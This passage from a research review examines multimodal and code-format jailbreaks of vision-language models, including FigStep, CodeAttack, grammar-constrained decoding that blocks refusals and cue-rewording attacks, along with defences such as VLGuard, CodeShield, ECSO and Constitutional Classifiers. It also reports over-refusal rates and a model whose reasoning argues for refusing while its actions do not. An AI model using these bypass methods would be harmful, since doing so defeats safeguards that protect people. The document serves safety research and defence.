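| Harmless and ordinary, neuron study | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| Harmless but risky-sounding, blank-image study | 50.3% | 77.6% |

The two studies' results for harmful requests are almost identical. The large effect appears only on borderline requests, which the neuron study did not include.

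The neuron study's figures also suggest that the threshold moves in some models. Using them in the formula for c gives a fall of about 0.36 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.58 for Qwen3-VL-2B, compared with 0.52 and 0.73 in the blank-image study. For the other models that both studies tested, the blank image changed the neuron study's results by about six requests or fewer out of 472, too few to show whether the threshold moved. The neuron study's researchers noticed that any image made Qwen3-VL-2B stricter, but treated the model as an exception. They also limited their conclusion to requests that models usually refuse.

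The studies conflict over whether an image without content can affect refusal, and the blank-image study has the stronger evidence on this question. They conflict less over whether the text matters more than the image. The two effects are on the same scale, because replacing a harmless request with a harmful one moves the z-transformed refusal rate by d′, and adding the blank image moves it on average by the change in c. In all 22 settings, d′ for text alone was larger than the change in c. Even in LLaVA-1.5 Clean, one of the models that the image affected most, d′ was 1.11 and the change in c was 0.85. Refusal in these tests depended primarily on the text, but also on whether there was an image.

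### Blank images as a control for attacks

Studies of image attacks often compare the attack with the same request sent as text, so the difference includes any effect an ordinary image would have had. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, measured this effect separately by sending 750 harmful requests as text alone, with a blank image, and with a related harmful picture. The table gives the share of answers that a trained classifier labeled harmful.

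| Model | Request alone | Blank image | Harmful picture | Share of the increase already present with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1% | 54.1% | 68.1% | 67% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 8.7% | 34.0% | 43.9% | 72% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2.8% | 8.8% | 23.5% | 29% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.0% | 23.3% | 30.7% | 76% |
| GPT-4V | 4.8% | 3.9% | 7.2% | none |

On LLaVA-1.5, a blank image alone produced 28 points of the 42-point increase between the first and third columns, so comparing only those columns would overstate the harmful picture's effect. In their study of activation shifts, Liu and colleagues found that a blank image accounted for an even larger share of the increase. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5, it raised unsafe answers from 1.9% to 56.9%, close to the 61.5% for the original pictures.

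When a blank image makes a model refuse more often, a text-only baseline can hide the effect of an attack image. The neuron study paired typed harmful requests with images of the same words. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of the requests as text alone, 95.6% with a blank image and 88.1% with an image of the words. The written words therefore lowered refusals by 7.5 points compared with a blank image, even though refusals rose by 2.5 points compared with text alone. GLM-4.1V refused 79.2%, 71.8% and 67.8% under the same three conditions, so most of the drop from its text-only rate also occurred with a blank image.

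Studies of over-refusal also need a blank-image control. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) gave harmless instructions to a version of Qwen2-VL-7B that had extra safety training on images. The model refused 17.6% of them as text alone, 32.6% with a relevant picture and 42.2% with a white image. Dangerous content in the pictures did not cause the extra refusals, since the model refused most often when the image was blank.

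This problem affects how to interpret FigStep's results. Moving its unfinished list from text to an image added 32 points to the success rate on the larger LLaVA-1.5. Liu and colleagues found that a blank image alone raised that model's rate of unsafe answers from 0.7% to 38.5%, so some or even all of FigStep's gain might have come from the presence of an image. But unrelated photographs made no difference to LLaVA in the MM-SafetyBench tests, so the evidence is not entirely consistent. The presence of an image is a much less likely explanation for MiniGPT-4, because a blank image added only six points in the tests by Li and colleagues, whereas moving the list into an image added 60.

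On newer models, most attack images draw more harmful answers than a blank image does. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models, with and without an unrelated photograph. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the requests sent alone and to none sent with the photograph, but to 28% with an attack that spreads the request over a grid of small pictures. On GLM-4.1V-Thinking, the rate was 8.6% for requests sent alone, 10.9% with the photograph and 73% with the FigStep attack.

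These figures rule out the presence of an image as the main cause, but they do not isolate the effect of writing the request in the image, because FigStep also changes the typed instruction. Isolating that effect would require a control that sends FigStep's list and instruction as typed text with a blank image. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues ran that control.

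## Safety training in the missing format

If a model refuses a harmful request in plain text but answers it in an image or a program, an obvious repair is to add examples in that format to its safety training. Developers pair harmful requests in the format with refusals and harmless ones with ordinary answers, then train the model on both. The training minimizes a loss of the form

L = L_harmful + γ × L_harmless

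Each term measures how unlikely the model is to produce the desired responses, and γ sets the weight of the harmless examples.

Safety training in the missing format can have three outcomes. The model may learn a format-specific patch and refuse more harmful requests only in the format it was trained on. It may apply a stricter threshold and refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Or it may get better at recognizing harm and refuse more harmful requests in other formats too, with little effect on harmless ones.

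| Outcome | Harmful requests, trained format | Harmful requests, other formats | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format-specific patch | more refusals | little change | little change |
| Stricter threshold | more refusals | more refusals | more refusals |
| Better recognition | more refusals | more refusals | little change |

Testing a model only on harmful requests in the trained format can't show whether the training fixed more than that format. For instance, the fall in CodeAttack's success on newer models seems to be a format-specific patch, but the evidence for this is that other code wrappers still worked. Jiang and colleagues made a different kind of repair when they trained a model to read letters drawn in ASCII art, since that training included no refusals.

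### VLGuard

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduced VLGuard, which it describes as the first safety training set for vision-language models. VLGuard has 2,000 training images, 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless, with about 3,000 instruction-response pairs written by a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Each harmless image comes with one harmless and one harmful instruction, so the model has to use the text to decide whether to refuse. Each harmful image comes with one instruction and a response that explains the harm.

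The researchers either mixed VLGuard into a model's original training data or fine-tuned the finished model on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples. With the second method, the share of harmful instructions about harmless images that the smaller LLaVA-1.5 answered fell from 87.5% to 0.9%. FigStep's success rate fell from 90.4% to zero, although VLGuard contains no FigStep images.

That zero is weaker evidence than it looks. VLGuard's images include memes and advertisements, which often contain writing, so text in images was probably not new to the model. The researchers also counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so a zero means only that every response contained such a phrase. They did not test harmless lists in FigStep's layout, so the model may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a FigStep image.

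They did test over-refusal on XSTest, a set of 200 harmful typed questions and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The table adds the sensitivity d′ and threshold c, calculated as in the blank-image experiments.

| Model (7B) | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5 | 90.5% | 26.0% | 1.95 | −0.33 |
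| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.5% | 8.8% | 1.98 | 0.36 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with VLGuard and ordinary examples | 94.0% | 19.2% | 2.43 | −0.34 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with VLGuard only | 100% | 58.4% | undefined | undefined |

Training Vicuna on images had made it less willing to refuse without changing how well it told harmful questions from harmless ones. For typed requests, VLGuard's main effect was to make the refusal threshold stricter again, returning it almost exactly to where it had been. Sensitivity also rose by 0.44, but that is only about two standard errors with this many questions. The last row shows that without the ordinary examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless questions.

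VLGuard may also explain why a blank image made LLaVA-1.5 Mixed stricter and LLaVA-1.5 Clean looser, since only Mixed had VLGuard in its training data. A blank image contains nothing harmful, so Mixed seems to have learned, in part, to refuse more whenever there is an image.

### Whether text-only training is enough

Zong and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on a text-only safety dataset. Harmful answers to plain typed requests fell from 6.45% to zero, but FigStep still succeeded 87% of the time. They concluded that safety training for these models needs images.

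Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, came to the opposite conclusion using unlearning, which trains a model away from unwanted outputs. They changed only the language model inside LLaVA, using the loss

L = −0.5 × L_harmful answer + L_refusal + L_drift

Because of the minus sign, training makes harmful answers less likely. The second term makes refusals more likely, and the third keeps responses to harmless prompts close to those of the original model. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on image attacks. The table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. Jailbreak in Pieces and miniJailBreakV are collections of attacks that combine text and images.

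| Training | Typed harmful requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% |
| Unlearning on text only | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Refusals of FigStep images | 15.1% | 61.1% | 38.2% |
| Unlearning on FigStep images | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| Refusals of attacks from eight sources | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% |

Learning to refuse FigStep images barely helped against other image attacks, as would be expected if the model had learned to refuse only that format. Training on refusals of more varied attacks helped much more, though the last figure in that row was measured on the same collection that supplied the training data. The text-only model did best, but its training data also covered more kinds of harm than FigStep's 500 questions. Chakraborty and colleagues say that this coverage matters more than whether the data include images. They checked that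 the unlearned model could still answer ordinary questions about images, but not whether it refused harmless requests that sound risky, so a stricter threshold for refusing could explain part of the gain.

In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why text-only training failed in one study and succeeded in the other. In most image safety tests, the typed part of the prompt already reveals the harm, so a model can refuse without looking at the image. In four of these tests, a safety classifier flagged almost every harmful prompt from its text alone. On tests like these, ordinary refusal training on text did about as well as training with images. Training with images worked better on VLSBench, a set of 2,241 prompts that each pair a harmless-sounding question with an image that makes it dangerous.

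This fits the FigStep result, because FigStep's typed instruction is neutral. It fits the unlearning result less well, since some typed prompts in Jailbreak in Pieces suggest a crime and others do not. Hu and colleagues also repeated the text-only unlearning on LLaVA-1.5, and the model then scored zero on two tests of general ability and tended to repeat itself, which could be enough to make it look safe. Chakraborty and colleagues saw no such collapse, so the outcome must depend heavily on how the unlearning is done.

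Safety training on text may still help with images, even if it isn't sufficient. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that models responded safely much less often when a harmless-looking question became harmful only through its image. They made safe responses more common by transferring safety signals from how the model processes unsafe text, without changing its weights. As with MARS, the text safeguards helped with images once something connected the two.

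### Learning the wrong cue

A model can also pass a safety test by learning an accidental pattern in its training data. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that VLGuard's harmful and harmless instructions tend to begin with different words. One common question word opens more than 80% of the harmless instructions, and the word "share" appears only in harmful ones.

They rewrote VLGuard's test instructions to begin with the word typical of the other group. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5 with VLGuard in its training data, the attack success rate rose from 0.23% to 55%. The 55% figure allows three tries, but a single try succeeded about a quarter of the time. Rewording the requests without the cue had little effect. In the other direction, the model refused 4.5% of the harmless instructions as written and 92% when they began with "share". The original LLaVA-1.5 refused 0.4% of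 them either way.

Much of the apparent safety therefore depended on a word unrelated to harm. This result doesn't fit neatly into any of the three outcomes, because the patch is specific to a style of wording within the trained format. The model was also much stricter on unfamiliar material, refusing 69% of the harmless questions from another safety dataset, SPA-VL, compared with 15% for the original model.

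Chen and colleagues recommend unlearning, which does not tie particular inputs to refusals. Their best version kept the attack success rate at 10% after the change of wording and refused only 8% of the harmless instructions that began with "share". But before any rewording, it refused only 5% of the harmful requests and gave irrelevant answers to 94%. The training had pushed the model's activations for harmful inputs towards random values, so the model did distinguish those inputs. A user, however, couldn't tell why the answer made no sense.

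### VLGuard on newer models

Recent models start out safer, which leaves VLGuard less to fix. In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on VLGuard. Safe responses to FigStep rose from 84% to 97%, but the refusal rate on MOSSBench, a collection of harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals, rose from 21% to 95%. This strongly suggests that the model adopted a stricter threshold for answering. The result might partly reflect too few ordinary examples in the training mix, the problem Zong and colleagues had when they used VLGuard alone.

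*When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a benchmark of risks in daily life, reports that training on VLGuard improved Qwen2.5-VL's overall performance by only about 1%, and that models trained this way often responded with a stock apology.

### Answers in the form of coordinates

Safety training can also miss an output format. Many vision-language models can answer by drawing a box around something in an image, which a robot or another program then acts on. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) sent five models 15,401 harmful requests in two versions with the same image and intent. One version asked for an answer in words, and the other asked for a box or a point.

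Every model refused less often when it had to answer with coordinates instead of words. On requests for direct harm, the average refusal rate was 63% for answers in words and 19% for coordinates. The gap was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused 94% of the time in words and 74% with coordinates. The gap remained when a system prompt told the models they could refuse by returning placeholder coordinates.

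The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on different safety examples. The table gives refusal rates for direct harm and for robot safety, a subject that none of the training data covered.

| Safety examples | Coordinates, direct harm | Coordinates, robot safety | Words, direct harm | Words, robot safety | Harmless (MOSSBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 4.9% | 78.0% | 45.7% | 15.3% |
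| Words only | 1.8% | 3.0% | 86.5% | 63.4% | 27.3% |
| Coordinates only | 94.2% | 71.3% | 95.6% | 84.8% | 55.0% |
| Both | 96.5% | 68.9% | 92.9% | 79.9% | 24.7% |

Refusals learned with coordinates carried over to words, but the reverse did not happen. The comparison is uneven because the coordinates-only mix had 100 refusals and the words-only mix had 20, though those 20 were enough to raise refusals in words on both subjects. The words-only mix also appears to have kept its ordinary pointing exercises, so the model was trained to give coordinates with no examples of refusing in that format. This may be why it refused less often in coordinates than the untrained model.

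Part of the apparent transfer from coordinates to words came from a stricter threshold for refusing. As the last column shows, the coordinates-only model refused more than half of the harmless MOSSBench requests, which it had to answer in words. The mix with both kinds of examples did much better. On direct harm, it raised refusals of harmful pointing requests from 9.7% to 96.5%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 1.0% to 3.7%. d′ rose from about 1.0 to 3.6, an increase far too large to come from a change in threshold alone.

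This is the best evidence here that training in a missing format can improve recognition of harm, but the harmless pointing requests resembled ones in the training data, and none covered robot safety, where the model had to generalize most. When Shayegani and colleagues left the harmless safety-related examples out of training, the model refused nearly all the harmful pointing requests, but also every harmless one in their test of social bias.

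### When only code is allowed

The problem is harder in code generation, because a refusal in prose may be impossible. Developers often use grammar-constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would make the output invalid in a chosen programming language. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) shows that an attacker who can impose such a constraint can keep a model from expressing its refusal. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model starts with an apology 95% of the time and with code 5% of the time. If only code is valid, the software rescales the 5% to 100%, so the model always starts with code.

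Across five commercially hosted models, including GPT-5, the constraint raised the average success rate of malicious coding requests from 22% to 67%. GPT-5 often responded safely with code that did nothing, but this was a fixed pattern that a narrower constraint could rule out.

The researchers therefore propose CodeShield, which teaches a model to produce varied, harmless code when it can't refuse in words. For each of 2,000 malicious requests, they collected a prose refusal, a harmful program and five unrelated programs from a public dataset. They then trained the model to rank the responses:

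prose refusal > unrelated harmless code > harmful code

Each request gives ten pairs of a better and a worse response, or 20,000 in total. For a pair with better response y⁺ and worse response y⁻, the loss is

−log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)), where s(y) = β × log(P_new(y) / P_original(y))

σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the better response becomes more likely relative to the worse one than it was under the original model. The prose refusal ranks highest, and if the constraint rules out prose, harmless code still ranks above harmful code.

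The table compares CodeShield with training that used the same requests but taught only prose refusals. It gives average attack success rates on two benchmarks.

| Model | Output | Original | Prose refusals only | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Any | 28.4% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| | Code only | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Any | 71.9% | 34.3% | 22.6% |
| | Code only | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
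| Llama 3 8B | Any | 54.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| | Code only | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

On Qwen2.5-Coder, training on prose refusals barely helped when the output had to be code. It partly carried over to code on the other two models. CodeShield worked on all three. Even when another model adjusted the constraint over ten rounds to defeat CodeShield, attack success rates were at most 13%.

The effect on ordinary programming varied. The share of standard exercises that a model solved on the first try fell by about 2 points on Qwen2.5-Coder and 7 on Llama 3, and rose by 2 on Qwen2.5-7B. But those exercises don't resemble malware, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how CodeShield treats legitimate security work, where a mistake would give the user unrelated code with no explanation. Shayegani and colleagues avoided this problem for coordinates. One of their trained versions returned placeholder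 coordinates and put the refusal in a text label, which a program can process and a person can read. An attacker who controls the grammar could presumably forbid such labels in code.

### Defenses against combined techniques

Even if a developer covers each known format, an attacker can combine several techniques. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested this on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*. They report a success rate of 14.3% for a single technique and 71.4% for a combination. They conclude that training against individual techniques did not extend to combinations.

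The percentages look more precise than they are, because each is a share of only seven categories of harm: one of seven in the first case and five of seven in the second. With so few categories, the difference could be chance. The techniques were also ways of framing a request in text, so the result doesn't show how often combinations of formats work on images or code. It is still a reason to test such combinations, and it agrees with the 2023 work by Wei and colleagues, whose strongest attacks mixed several methods.

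### Reasoning about a safety policy

Training a model to think about what a request means and whether a policy allows it could in principle help in any format the model can read. In deliberative alignment, a strong reasoning model receives a request and the relevant safety policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developer then trains the same model or another one to produce that reasoning and answer without the policy in the prompt.

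Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, applied deliberative alignment to six small models. The models learned to reason about safety but kept some of their old unsafe behavior. For many of the requests that drew an unsafe answer, most of eight sampled responses were safe, so the model had learned to respond appropriately but didn't do so reliably. Unsafe responses also had internal activations closer to those of the original model. All the tests used jailbreaks in ordinary text, so the results are not direct evidence about other formats.

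Rong and colleagues compared two kinds of reasoning-based training with VLGuard on the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. Think-in-Safety trains a model to reason about possible risks. SafeGRPO, their own method, has the model describe the image, judge the image and the text separately, judge the two together, and then answer or refuse. Training rewards each attempt by a fixed rule:

reward = format × (0.5 × labels + 0.5 × behavior)

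The format term is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise. The behavior term is 1 only if the model classifies the combination of image and text correctly and then refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one. The label term is also 0 if the model misclassifies the combination. Otherwise it is 0.5, plus 0.25 each for classifying the image and the text correctly. A model that misclassifies only the text but responds properly therefore receives 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875, while one that refuses a harmless request receives at most half the full reward.

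| Training | Safe on FigStep | Safe on SIUO | Harmless requests refused (MOSSBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 89.9% | 27.0% |
| VLGuard | 96.3% | 90.4% | 98.3% |
| Think-in-Safety | 98.4% | 91.3% | 68.7% |
| SafeGRPO | 99.6% | 93.9% | 24.3% |

SIUO pairs images and texts that are harmless separately but harmful together. VLGuard barely improved the model's score there, even though it made the model refuse almost everything in MOSSBench. SafeGRPO improved both safety scores and slightly reduced over-refusal, which is what better recognition would produce. Think-in-Safety also involves reasoning but still caused many needless refusals, so the reward for answering harmless requests may matter as much as the reasoning. SafeGRPO's training data included 300 images of written text, so FigStep does not test it on a format missing from its training.

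A model's answer also has to follow from its reasoning. VisionReasoner-7B, one of the models that Shayegani and colleagues tested, writes out its reasoning before it gives coordinates. On requests that relied on social stereotypes, the model argued for refusing in 64.5% of its reasoning traces but still pointed at someone in more than 99% of all cases.

OpenAI's open models give a rough idea of how well this kind of training works with code. gpt-oss-20b, which Shida and colleagues say was trained with deliberative alignment, mostly resisted CodeAttack in the *BreakFun* tests. In the study by Zhang, Lu and Li, the larger GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful responses to about 13% of the malicious coding requests when it could answer freely, and to about 65% when it could answer only in code.

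## Converting inputs to text and checking outputs

To train a model to refuse in every format, a developer has to know which formats attackers will use. Two other defences avoid this problem by making the safety decision on ordinary text. The first converts the input to plain text before the model answers, by transcribing the words in an image, describing a picture or restating an oddly formatted prompt. The second checks the model's answer, which is usually readable prose or code whatever the format of the request.

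### ECSO step by step

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases a conversion defence called ECSO on two observations about the vision-language models of the time. When five models received 1,110 harmful typed requests, each with a harmless image, four gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time, but all five nearly always did so without the image. The models were also good at judging finished answers. LLaVA-1.5 and one other model correctly classified more than 95% of 1,000 LLaVA-1.5 answers, half of them unsafe, with or without the image.

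ECSO needs no further training and has four steps:

1. The model answers the request as usual, with the image.
2. The same model judges whether its answer is harmful. If it finds no harm, the user receives the answer.
3. Otherwise, the model describes the image in words. It has the request in front of it, so that the description can include the relevant details.
4. The model answers again from the request and the description, without the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

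The table gives the share of harmless answers from LLaVA-1.5 7B on eight categories of MM-SafetyBench.

| Image | Without ECSO | With ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| Written phrase | 48.1% | 90.3% |
| Both | 48.8% | 86.4% |

The paper gives lower starting averages for the last two rows, 31.7% and 32.1%. The figures here are averages of the paper's category results, and they match the gains it reports. Gou and colleagues left out the benchmark's other five categories because even text-only models did badly on them. ECSO can only restore refusals that the language model would give in text.

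When the same requests were typed without an image, 81.9% of the answers were harmless. ECSO did better with all three kinds of image, so conversion cannot explain the whole gain. Gou and colleagues credit the instruction in the last step, and another of their experiments supports this. On the 1,110 typed requests, ECSO raised LLaVA's share of harmless answers by 71.3 points, to 91.8%. The share was still 85.6% when they left the image in the last step alongside its description, so removing the image contributed only about six points. Removing it mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the image.

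### ECSO on newer models

Only answers that fail the self-check get a second attempt. Let h be the share of answers that are harmful without ECSO, d the share of those that the model recognizes as harmful, and s the share of recognized cases in which the second answer is safe. If no safe answer becomes harmful, the share that remains harmful is:

h × (1 − d × s)

For written phrases on LLaVA, ECSO cut the share of harmful answers from 51.9% to 9.7%, so it repaired about 81% of them (d × s ≈ 0.81).

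In *SafeSteer*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found much smaller gains against FigStep, especially on newer models. They also measured accuracy on MM-Vet, a test of general visual abilities.

| Model | FigStep success, without / with ECSO | Harmful answers repaired | MM-Vet accuracy, without / with ECSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 42.8% / 25.4% | 41% | 31.0% / 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 35.2% / 25.4% | 28% | 57.5% / 16.1% |
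| Qwen3-VL 8B | 12.6% / 13.2% | none | 46.6% / 47.5% |

Most of the attacks already failed against Qwen3-VL. The few harmful answers it still gave may be ones it does not classify as harmful, in which case using it to check them would not help.

The fall in Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy is harder to explain. ECSO returns an answer unchanged if it passes the self-check, so a loss of 41 points suggests that at least 41% of these ordinary questions went on to the description stage. In the original tests, the false alarm rate was below 5% for every model. Either Qwen2.5-VL's self-check was inaccurate or the setup differed from the original tests.

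*GuardAlign* (2026) also reports only marginal safety gains from ECSO across six models. ETA, another method that checks and revises a finished answer, did better, cutting unsafe responses from 66.4% to 20.8% on LLaVA-1.5 13B. Both methods largely preserved the models' usefulness.

ECSO also did little against code wrappers on commercial models. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested it on five such models in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, using CodeAttack and harmful requests restated as formal logic. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, CodeAttack succeeded 83% of the time with or without ECSO. Attaching an unrelated image cut the success rate to 10% with ECSO but made almost no difference without it. They hypothesize that ECSO's second check takes effect only when there is an image.

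Attaching an image to every prompt would be impractical because, even without ECSO, it raised refusals of harmless requests from 11% to 78% on Flash-Lite and from 3% to 62% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These increases were larger than any in the blank-image study of open models. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a detector that attached the image only when a prompt looked encoded, which brought Flash-Lite's refusals back to 11%. The detector recognized nearly all the code wrappers but only 12% to 16% of the requests in formal logic.

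### What conversion costs

A description leaves out most of what is in a picture. Gou and colleagues give the example of a question about two elephants. When the model was given the question before describing the image, it included the elephants' positions, and it could then answer correctly without the image. A general description left the positions out, and the model answered incorrectly.

Conversion can also misread the input, especially symbol codes and drawn riddles. If a rewriting step does not recover the hidden meaning, it can remove whatever would have made the model refuse, as seems to have happened when GPT-3.5 paraphrased ArtPrompt's drawings. Restating the request works better when the model decodes it, as in most of Bin Safi's tests.

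The extra steps take time. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, ECSO made two calls to the model if the first answer passed the self-check and four if it failed. Zeng and colleagues found that ECSO cut Qwen2.5-VL's speed from 98 to 29 tokens per second. According to *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025), ECSO and ETA can check an answer only once it is complete. The user therefore cannot start reading while the model writes.

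Some harm arises only from the combination of an image and a request, so a filter that checks the two separately would pass both. *DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) transcribes any writing in the image, describes the main object and the most prominent regions, and puts this text and the user's request into one prompt. The protected model then judges that prompt as a whole and either refuses or answers.

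DefenSee reduced the success rate of MM-SafetyBench attacks on MiniGPT-4 to below 1.7%. Wang and colleagues tested it only on MiniGPT-4 and a LLaVA model, both older systems, and used the much stronger GPT-4o to write the descriptions, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-4o's better reading of the images. Unlike the steering method of D'Incà and colleagues, DefenSee needs no access to a model's activations, so a company could add it to a commercial model.

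### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic turned to separate classifiers partly because refusal training did not reliably carry over between formats. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) say that the gains from training models to refuse successful attacks did not reliably extend, for example, from text to code.

Their system has an input classifier that checks the request and an output classifier that checks the answer. To train both, they wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the content to block and the content to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked content includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed content includes school chemistry. A model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers on these subjects. They varied the examples by translating and rewording them and by applying known jailbreaks, then trained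 language models to tell harmful examples from harmless ones.

The output classifier updates its score after every token to estimate whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The classifier can therefore check an answer while the user reads it, which ECSO cannot do.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submission got all ten answers with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict for normal use.

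A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was more practical. In automated tests using attack methods it had not been trained on, it reduced the attack success rate from 86% to below 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations (19 in a sample of 5,000) and increased the computation required by 23.7%.

These results are for both classifiers together. On a sample of prompts from the human testers, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. There is no figure for the output classifier alone, so it is unclear how much protection it could have provided by itself.

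### Judging the answer with the request

An answer whose meaning depends on the request can look harmless to a classifier that sees only the answer. For this reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the request together with the answer as it is generated. They then reduced the compute required by first screening exchanges with a less compute-intensive classifier and sending only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

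In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the protected model's activations. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combined the two scores to make the final decision.

The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's answers.

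| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large, and the final system refused only about one request in 2,000 when Anthropic ran it on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Outside the bounty program, experts also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed considerable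 effort and automated tools.

### Output checks and unusual formats

An attack can change the format of a request without changing the format of the answer. Someone who sends a request as a picture usually still wants instructions they can read. A classifier trained on harmful instructions in text may therefore detect the answer even if its training data included no requests of that kind.

Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of this, as their output classifiers did better on unfamiliar attack methods than on familiar ones. They suggest that the unfamiliar changes were in the requests, so the answers may still have resembled those in the training data. They also suspect that these attacks made the model's answers worse, and that the worse answers looked more suspicious. This second advantage could shrink as models get better at reading odd formats, but the first should remain.

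Azulay and colleagues tested an output check on requests sent as images. They ran Qwen3Guard-Stream, a text classifier with only 0.6 billion parameters, on models' answers to their symbol code. It flagged most of the harmful answers and few of the refusals. The researchers attribute the misses partly to the classifier's small size and partly to errors by the judges that had labelled the answers.

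This is a useful result for such a small model, but refusals are easy to distinguish from harmful instructions. Azulay and colleagues did not report how often the classifier flagged detailed answers to legitimate questions, where false alarms would matter. They also tested the classifier on only one of their four attacks.

Another output check, MLLM-Protector, detects harmful answers and rewrites them. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, it cut FigStep's success rate on Qwen2.5-VL from 35.2% to 14.6%, but lowered accuracy on MM-Vet from 57.5% to 39.0%. On Qwen3-VL, it barely reduced FigStep's success rate and still lowered accuracy by almost five percentage points.

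A classifier protects only against the kinds of harm it has learned to recognize, so one trained on chemical weapons will not reliably catch fraud. It is also most likely to block legitimate work when that work is close to the subject it screens for. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

Code is harder to judge than prose because the same program may have both harmful and legitimate uses, and an unfinished program may be useless. When Zhang and colleagues had four language models judge the same answers to CodeAttack, the resulting success rates differed by a factor of two to four, mainly because the judges disagreed about partly finished code. Coordinates are even harder to judge because a classifier needs the image to know what a box surrounds.

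### What developers have disclosed about images

Anthropic has published little about how its classifiers handle images. Sharma and colleagues mention that some participants tried putting text in images, but do not give separate results for those attempts. Cunningham and colleagues do not report a separate test on images. Such a test would be especially useful for their final system, because its first stage is a probe on the protected model's activations, and Zou and colleagues' probe, which was trained on text, missed most unsafe image requests. Anthropic's probe may do better because it also monitors activations while the model writes its answer.

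Zhang and colleagues provide some outside evidence about Anthropic's filter on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The filter returned empty responses to 82% to 93% of their code prompts, with or without an unrelated image attached. The harmful requests were in the typed text, so these prompts did not test whether the filter catches requests inside images.

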